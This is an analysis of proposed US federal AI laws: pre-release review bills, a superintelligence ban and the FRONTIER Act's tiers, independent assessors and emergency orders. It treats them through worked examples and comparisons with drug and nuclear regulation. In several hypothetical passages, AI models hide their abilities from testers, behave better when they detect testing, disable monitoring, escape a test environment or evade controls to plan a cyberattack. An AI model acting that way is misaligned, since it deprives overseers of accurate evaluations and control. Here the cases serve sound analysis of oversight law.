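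Four bills have since proposed that federal officials examine models before release, or that the government ban some of them. None is law. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which senators introduced on 19 December 2024, lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and two bills from September 2026, the American AI Security Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

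### What an agency's silence means

A law that requires review has to specify what happens if the agency does not respond. Under a default-approve rule, the developer may go ahead unless the agency objects in time, while a default-deny rule makes the developer wait for permission, however long that takes.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have needed FDA approval before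 selling a new drug.

The default also determines what happens when an agency is short of staff. An overworked agency lets dangerous models through under default-approve and holds up safe ones under default-deny. Cutting the agency's budget would therefore loosen a default-approve law or tighten a default-deny one, without Congress amending either.

### The 2024 bill: a review office in the Commerce Department

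Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties sponsored the 2024 bill, S. 5616. As introduced, it would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whom the president would appoint with Senate confirmation. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, compared with 15 in the 2026 drafts for CAISI. Eight other federal bodies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, would each lend it at least one employee.

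The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology and hacking. A covered model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". This condition is odd because the bill is about reviewing models before anyone can use them. A court would probably read it to include a model that a developer is about to release.

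The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it on its own model and submit the results. Officials would compare them with a baseline of how well someone could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. For example, if 5 of 100 volunteers could plan a key step in making a pathogen using only ordinary resources, and 20 of 100 could do so with the model's help, the model would add 15 percentage points. A scoring rubric would determine whether the model's safeguards are still sufficient. The bill leaves the office to write that rubric, so the office rather than Congress would decide how much added risk is too much.

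The Under Secretary could choose whether to review a model at all. A review would have to end within 90 days, and the Under Secretary could prohibit release only after finding insufficiently mitigated risks and notifying the developer within five days of finishing. If the office never opened a review, it would have no finding on which to base a prohibition. This is a default-approve system, with two complications:

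- The 90 days begin when the Under Secretary accepts the developer's notice. An official who rejected incomplete notices could do what Kelsey did.
- The bill does not specify what follows if a review overruns. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency did not lose its power merely by missing a statutory deadline. A developer would have a better case if the office missed the five-day notice, because the bill makes that notice a condition of the power to prohibit.

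A developer that lost would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review, which the office would have to finish within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90. Using every stage in turn, with five days for each notice, would take:

90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days

That excludes the time the developer needs to fix the model. The Secretary is also the Under Secretary's superior, so the appeal could correct a mistake but would not be independent of the department.

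### The 2025 bill: tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal took a different approach in September 2025 with their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without meeting these requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

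The AI evaluation bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to take part in evaluation and supply information before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass any test. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) likewise describes a requirement to submit product information before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria.

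The department could still cause a long delay because the bill doesn't define "participate". If officials decided that participating means completing the tests, they could hold up a release indefinitely, since the bill sets no deadline for testing and creates no appeal process. The developer could probably sue, but it would have to either wait for the court or release the model and risk the daily fine. At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million. That is 73 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and less than 1 percent for one that takes in $50 billion.

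The program is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at most tasks), "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but the definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution.

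### One model under both bills

Imagine a company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. Its data center can perform 10^20 operations a second in theory and achieves 40 percent of that in practice:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

Assume that each bill is in force and its agency has staff and rules.

The 2024 bill requires data centers of this size to report to the office, so officials would know about the facility before training began. During training, the company would have to follow federal standards for red-teaming (having testers attack the model to find its flaws) and report how it did so. But the office's power to prohibit covers deployment, so it could not use that power to stop the training run.

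Under the 2025 bill, the company's duties begin when it takes steps to start training. If the Department of Energy asked for the training data on day 10 and the company refused, the fine would reach at least $48 million by day 58. The company could lawfully avoid the fine only by cooperating. Again, nobody could order the training to stop.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 58 and its engineers then use it for two months. Neither bill counts this internal use as deployment, because both define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. If a thief stole the weights in month three, the 2024 bill's review would not yet have started.

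On day 120, the company notifies the Commerce Department that it wants to release the model, and the office accepts the notice. The evaluation shows that the model gives substantial help with a pathogen. The office has until day 210 to finish its review and until day 215 to prohibit the release. Under the 2025 bill, the Department of Energy could report the same finding to the company, but the company could still release the model the next day.

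Now suppose the model gives no help with weapons or hacking but hides its abilities from testers and tries to disable monitoring. The office in the 2024 bill could prohibit models, but this behaviour alone would not justify a prohibition, because the bill forbids the office to require evaluations for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The 2025 bill calls the behaviour "scheming" and tells the program to collect data on it. The program could test for it but could not block the model.

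### Mandatory testing by the NSA

The American AI Security Act would make a version of the June 2026 order's voluntary review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September 2026. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA full access before release. The agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the June order covers only cyber capabilities.

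Mills calls these reviews mandatory but does not report that the NSA could block a release, and mentions no deadline, penalty or appeal. A duty to give access is much weaker than a duty to obtain approval, as the 2025 bill shows.

The NSA has expert hackers and intelligence on foreign attackers, which a new civilian office would take years to match. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems and benefits from undiscovered software flaws. It would get early access to models that are good at finding these flaws, and the public could not easily check whether it used that access only for safety testing.

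Senate negotiators have gone further in a draft that Reuters described in September. It would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### A ban and a Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules for resuming it.

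The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in the other federal bills, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, would be over that line if leaked figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens are right:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

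The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few government departments are ever fully staffed, so a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured AI would have a strong reason to fill them quickly.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Every stage would be prohibited by default, so the imagined company could not have begun training until the department was running and had given it a charter.

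Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Whether a system meets the first definition depends on which humans it is compared with, since a model could outperform an average adult at most written tasks and still be worse than the best specialist at each. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill uses similar wording but also requires that a system be able to work autonomously for long periods and to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar broadened the test by dropping those two conditions, and they attached a ban to it, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal had used it mainly to direct research.

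Casar also said that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. The difference matters because AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues. Deception is an especially poor trigger for a ban because any model that can play a bluffing game can deceive someone.

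In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade the bans, and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. That term usually means that the government dissolves a company.

The four bills compare as follows.

| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | American AI Security Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
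| Trigger | Planned release of a model above 10^26 operations | Start of training above 10^26 operations | Planned release of one of the most powerful models | 10^25 operations or more, or superintelligence at any size |
| Who decides | Under Secretary of Commerce | Department of Energy tests but does not approve | NSA tests | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Test | Sufficient safeguards against weapons and cyber risks | No pass mark | Potential help with cyberattacks and weapons | Rules the department would write, plus the outright bans |
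| Deadline | 90 days | None | None reported | None reported |
| If the agency is silent | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead if the developer has cooperated | Not reported | Release stays unlawful |
| Penalty | Set in a separate enforcement section | At least $1 million a day | Not reported | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Appeal | Second review, then the Secretary of Commerce | None in the bill | Not reported | None reported |

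Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that endorsers of the Sanders–Casar bill include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Some people who want strict regulation also oppose the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency, as he did before the Senate in 2023, and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he considers a permanent ban by one country excessive. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for "a more measured approach". Even without the ban, a department that could license or refuse models would be a major change, and the sponsors might have found more allies for it if they had proposed it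 in a separate bill.

### Some harms cannot be undone

The case for approval in advance depends on how a developer releases a model. A company can switch off a model that users reach through its servers, but if it publishes the weights, people will copy them within hours and nobody can recall them. Emergency powers to shut a model down, such as those that Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes, would do little about copies on private computers. The 2024 and 2025 bills treat both kinds of release alike, as deployment. A narrower law could require advance approval only for publishing weights, since that can't be undone.

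Even a model on a company's servers can contribute to irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen. The victims may not be the developer's customers, and they will not have agreed to the risk. Lawsuits afterward deter carelessness only up to the amount the developer can pay.

Whether a review is worth its delay depends on a simple comparison:

p × c × H > D

Review is worthwhile if p × c × H > D, where p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe without review, c is the chance that review would prevent it, H is the cost of the catastrophe and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay costs $2 billion and review would prevent half of such disasters. Review is then worthwhile if p is above 0.4 percent. If review would prevent only 5 percent, p has to be above 4 percent. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out safe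 models that officials wrongly block. But it explains why two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about licensing if one doubts that officials could recognize a dangerous model.

A licensing law could also protect developers, because the government has already stopped models without such a law. LawAI criticizes the government for using legally questionable powers, which were designed for other purposes, without giving the company due process, and it wants Congress to fix the problem quickly. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, the company received a letter and had to comply at once. The 2024 bill would at least have given developers written reasons, a second review and an appeal within a fixed time.

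### Delay, incumbents and the missing test

Delaying a model's release can also cause harm. A model that can find software flaws can help hospitals and banks repair them, and while it waits for approval, attackers may be using a foreign model. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would begin first.

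Review also tends to favour large companies. Preparing an application costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and a company with several products can earn money from the others while one is under review. A start-up with a single model might run out of cash during the 280-day process in the 2024 bill. The bill declares that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but its section on reviews gives small companies no shorter route. The compute threshold exempts many of them as long as their models stay below it.

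The most serious objection is that there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit it. A better prompt or new tools may bring it out a week after release. A model that can detect testing may also behave better during the test than after release. Under default-deny, officials who cannot tell whether a model is safe can either refuse every model or approve models based on paperwork. Neither would make the public much safer than a good default-approve system, and refusing every model would be very expensive.

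This objection is weaker when applied to refusing models that fail a test. Officials do not need a complete theory of AI safety to keep a model off the market if it has been shown to help amateurs make a pathogen. The 2024 bill takes roughly this approach, limiting review to a few severe dangers and letting a model proceed unless officials find one. Its weakness is omitting loss of control, for which tests are less mature and a mistake could be just as serious.

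### How far the drug comparison goes

Drug approval works because the FDA and the companies mostly agree on what counts as evidence. A company proposes a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, compares patients who take it with similar patients who do not, and sells the same pill it tested. A general-purpose model has no single use or dose, and its developer may update it every few weeks. To get around the first problem, the 2024 bill would have models tested for specific harms instead of overall safety, but its section on reviews does not settle how much a model must change before it needs another review.

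Drug law offers a useful model for timing government review. A company may usually begin small, supervised human trials 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug without approval. An AI law could similarly let developers give a model to selected testers after a short wait unless the regulator objects, then require approval for wide release. It would need a separate rule for internal use, because a frontier model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

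### What stopped nuclear building?

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission licenses reactors before anyone may build or operate them, so it is a closer precedent than drug law for requiring approval before training begins. Congress created it in the 1970s by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. That history is a good reason not to let the department that promotes AI exports also decide which models are safe.

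Critics reply that this kind of regulation halted the construction of nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and no reactor went from first application to operation under it until 2023, when Vogtle 3 in Georgia entered service. The loss of those reactors cost money and also led to deaths every year from the smoke of the coal that utilities burned instead. Licensing officials were not held responsible for those deaths, but an accident at a reactor they had approved would have ended careers. Critics argue that an AI regulator would face the same lopsided incentives.

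But regulation was only part of the cause. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply in that period, and high interest rates made large projects very expensive. Changing safety rules added to the cost, especially when they forced builders to redo finished work. At Vogtle, the licence took about four years and construction another eleven. France also licensed its reactors, yet it brought more than 50 into operation between 1977 and 1999, largely by repeating a few standard designs. The record is better evidence against changing requirements halfway through a project than against licensing itself.

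Nuclear regulators also have a measurable safety goal, which an AI agency would lack. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail and use those estimates to calculate whether a design meets the goal. The estimates can be wrong, but the regulator and the company know what they are arguing about. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for an AI model that might deceive its operators.

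An AI regulator could copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing procedure more easily than its independence. The commission has five members with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party, whereas the president can dismiss the head of a cabinet department like the one Sanders and Casar propose at any time. Even fixed terms may not be enough to protect a regulator's independence. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the commission, four years before his term was due to end.

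## The FRONTIER Act and its proposed Office of AI Security

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want a federal regulator for frontier AI that would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license the private bodies that judge those plans. The regulator would not approve models before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model in an emergency. Their proposal has gone through three versions, and each gives the regulator's job to a different official.

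### From CAISI to an Office of AI Security

The design first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and also covered job training, cybersecurity and research. It would have written CAISI into law and made CAISI's director, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, the regulator of frontier developers.

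Those two roles conflict because CAISI tests models with developers' consent, and a developer may share less with a tester that also supervises it. Obernolte was sponsoring a separate bill to put CAISI into law, which the House Science Committee advanced on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's texts gave the director no regulatory power.

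The sponsors introduced the frontier AI part of their draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The bill doesn't mention CAISI and gives the powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It creates the post in one line of the definitions, which provides only that the Secretary appoints the holder. No section sets up an office, requires the Under Secretary to have relevant experience or fixes a term for the post.

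The July bill would let one cabinet member choose the country's main AI regulator without anyone else's agreement. This is probably constitutional, because Congress may let the head of a department appoint an official who works under a superior's direction, as the Supreme Court explained in *Edmond v. United States* (1997). It is still unusual, because the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

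Trahan's revisions of 19 November answer that criticism by putting a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge of an Office of AI Security. An assistant secretary usually ranks below an under secretary, but a confirmation hearing would let senators publicly question the nominee about technical knowledge and ties to the industry. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released the revisions as a section-by-section summary and said the full bill text would follow. H.R. 9925 was therefore still the only version introduced.

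| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July | Revisions, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Assistant secretary heading an Office of AI Security |
| Who decides on the appointment | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Needs Senate confirmation |
| Form | Discussion draft | Introduced bill | Summary, with bill text to follow |

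Between June and July the sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. They narrowed the bill's effect on state law to transparency, audits and incident reporting, but removed the three-year limit on that effect. The narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

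### Three tiers of developer

H.R. 9925 divides developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending as well as compute. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

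Here are three imagined firms, each of which has trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Firm | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $2 billion | Base | Revenue is too low for the large tier |
| B | $3 billion | $12 billion | Large | Revenue is too low for the very large tier |
| C | $20 billion | $15 billion | Very large | Passes both tests |

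Firm A must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and must report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Firm B must also publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it complies, register with the Under Secretary, and submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Firm C has all these duties and must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

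The June draft would not have covered Firm A, because it applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding year. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having to report to the government. The July bill only partly closes that gap. Firm A could spend $50 billion on AI instead of $2 billion and still not be required to have a safety framework, as long as its revenue stayed at $40 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford paperwork but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and a company that can spend billions on training can afford to write a safety plan.

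The definition of an affiliate may let other developers fall into a lower tier. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a conglomerate that owns a developer directly could argue that its own revenue does not count. A court might well reject that literal reading, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding the words "directly or".

The July bill defines an incident more broadly than California or New York does. It includes any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. A model that broke out of its test environment would probably qualify, though the bill does not define "loss of control". The June draft also included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The sponsors had good reason to drop that provision, because it might have covered every successful jailbreak and produced more reports than the regulator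 could handle.

For most violations of the transparency and reporting duties, the maximum penalty is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that withheld an incident report for 30 days could face up to $30 million in penalties. New York's act is unclear about how to count a continuing violation.

### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, after public notice and comment:

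1. minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks
2. rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs
3. criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties, such as another transparency report.

The first set of regulations would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which let developers choose how much to promise in their frameworks. But the bill does not clearly require frameworks to meet these regulations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the bill's own section on frameworks lists what they must cover without mentioning the regulations. The bill's penalties apply to violations of that section, so a developer with a weak framework could argue that it had covered every item on the list and could not be fined for falling short of the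 regulations.

To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that explains, among other things, how it will test a developer's precautions, how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them, how it will keep its methods current, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill's list of these two findings ends with "and", so the drafters may have cut a third late or forgotten to add it.

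The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- The IVO loses its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified fail the bill's test of acceptable risk.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its other obligations under the act.

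California's SB 813 had similar grounds in its 2025 version but only allowed the Attorney General to act on them. The federal bill also lets an IVO keep its licence after a model fails the test if the IVO identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and can show that the developer ignored the advice. This is sensible because it rewards assessors for documenting problems.

The bill does much less to hold careless assessors liable. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that it caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of that term from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. An IVO that followed the rules and the Under Secretary's recommendations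 could not be found to have committed such misconduct. Immunity would help to attract firms to a market in which one claim could bankrupt them, but it would leave the threat of losing a licence as almost the only deterrent to carelessness. Unlike the first version of SB 813, the bill gives developers no such immunity.

The duties would begin in stages. Large developers must have frameworks, audits and registrations in place a year after enactment. The deadline for very large developers to retain an IVO comes a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If that happened on the day the licensing rules were due, the deadline would be:

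180 + 365 = 545 days after enactment

If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty would never begin, so an administration that disliked the law could suspend its most demanding requirement by not acting on applications. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the assessment market will take years to set up, while the bill's limits on state law apply at once.

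### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm

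Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion, and the catastrophe it might cause would do $10 trillion of harm. The model passes as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 2 percent.

The test gives assessors a concrete question to answer, which SB 813 does not. Under the test, a model that helps to cure diseases may also justify some risk that a slightly better chatbot would not.

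But the test compares the wrong quantities, total expected harm and total benefits. Suppose the probability of harm is 1.5 percent and a $50 million safeguard would reduce it to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would cut the expected harm by $100 billion, 2,000 times its cost. The test would not require it, because the expected harm without it, $150 billion, is already less than the benefits. Negligence law has a better test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under that test, a developer would have to add the safeguard.

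The test also lets a more profitable model be more dangerous, and it doesn't account for who gains and who loses. A developer's customers would receive much of the $200 billion, while anyone could be a victim of an engineered disease. The probability is also so uncertain that two competent IVOs' estimates could differ by a factor of ten, and the developer chooses which IVO to hire.

ARI objects that the bill leaves AI companies to perform this cost-benefit analysis themselves. That is true of Firms A and B, which don't need an IVO. Firm C's IVO would do the analysis, but ARI is right that the company would still decide whether to release the model, because the bill does not forbid a developer from deploying a model that its IVO considers inadequate.

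A bad assessment leads mostly to reporting requirements with short deadlines. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to Firm C and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over the findings before the government sees them. Firm C has 14 days to describe how it will address the findings, and the IVO has another 7 to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the company must send the Under Secretary a response that includes the opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary may also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. This is the closest the bill comes to a power of inspection, and it applies only to the top tier. The licensing rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so a determined regulator might use them to require fixes.

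The procedure speeds up if the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only very large developers have IVOs, so nobody has this duty for Firms A and B. The Under Secretary must review those firms' incident reports but need not pass them on.

### An emergency order, step by step

The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, so an order can apply before the model is released. An order can also be narrow, for example cutting off one group of users or allowing use only with certain safeguards.

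Suppose Firm C's IVO decides on 1 March that a model the company uses internally is evading its controls and could launch a catastrophic cyberattack. The IVO must tell the Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary is not required to act, but in this case makes a preliminary determination that the danger is real and serves a provisional order on 5 March. Before serving the order, the Secretary should give Firm C notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.

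Firm C has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing and does so on 10 March. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, also hears the case, so the hearing is better suited to correcting a factual mistake than to persuading a Secretary who has already decided. A decision is due by 9 April.

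If the Secretary rules against Firm C on that day, the provisional order lasts another seven days, until 16 April. Otherwise it would end on 19 April, 45 days after it began. The Secretary must issue any final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding that sets out facts and reasons. A final order issued on 15 April would end on 14 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Firm C can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

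The deadlines put pressure on the government. If the Secretary failed to decide the hearing in time, no final order could follow, and the provisional order would expire on 19 April. The Secretary could not issue another one on the same facts. An understaffed department would therefore lose its orders by default. This protects developers from endless temporary bans, but it could also end the ban on a dangerous model because the department missed a deadline.

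No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, only the federal district court in Washington, DC can hear the case, and it can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

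A provisional order could thus keep a model off the market for 45 days without ordinary court review. The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June lasted 18 days, so under this bill, too, the episode could have ended before a judge reviewed it. But the company would have received the department's evidence and a hearing, and Congress a copy of the order within three days.

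Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. That is less frightening than it sounds for a company the size of Firm C:

$20 billion ÷ 1,095 days ≈ $18 million in revenue a day

Prison is a better deterrent, and a person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could be sentenced to up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm.

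An order covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading a suspension by copying the model's abilities into a new one. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, but not unconnected people who had already downloaded published weights.

### How much power is that?

The Secretary's discretion depends heavily on the word "imminent", which the bill defines badly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a model with a small but material chance of contributing to a disaster at some point in the next ten years, because the risk is present today even if the disaster is years away. A court might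 insist on more urgency, given that the section is about emergencies. The drafters should require that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause looks like a response to the June export letter, but it might not have stopped the letter, because it applies only where imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. The government could instead say that it was acting to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services, or that the danger was serious but not imminent. Officials could therefore avoid the strictest procedure, which is reserved for the most urgent danger, by claiming a lesser one.

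### A threshold that can only rise

In a set of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called H.R. 9925 "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws. The bill's treatment of the compute threshold is one of its worst flaws.

The Under Secretary may raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not. If the Under Secretary found a dangerous model below 10^26 operations, they could do nothing to include it.

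Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders would have trouble telling which models the law covered.

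Better algorithms will make the problem worse. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need this much in two years:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

That is about a ninth of the threshold. A developer whose best models were all below the threshold would owe no transparency reports for them, a theft of their weights would not be a critical safety incident, and the Secretary could not suspend them under the emergency section. The clause on exclusive procedure also covers only frontier models, so the government could still act against a smaller model with a surprise export letter, without the bill's hearings and deadlines. Developers who want those protections therefore have their own reason to dislike a threshold that excludes their best models.

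One argument for the one-way rule is that the base tier has no revenue floor, so a regulator who could lower the threshold might impose reporting duties on universities and small companies that Congress never meant to reach. Congress could prevent that by adding a revenue or spending floor for any model brought in by regulation. It could also use the bill's existing measure of spending on AI development. A company that has spent $10 billion in three years is a frontier developer in any ordinary sense, and a law could cover its most capable models whatever their size. Better engineering can shrink a single training run more easily than a company's total spending, because a company that saves compute on one model usually uses it on the next.

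### An office without a budget

The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. H.R. 9925 authorizes no money and gives no special hiring power. It charges large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the registration subsection. New York charges developers for administering its entire act, so a state office with a narrower job would have a more secure income than the federal regulator.

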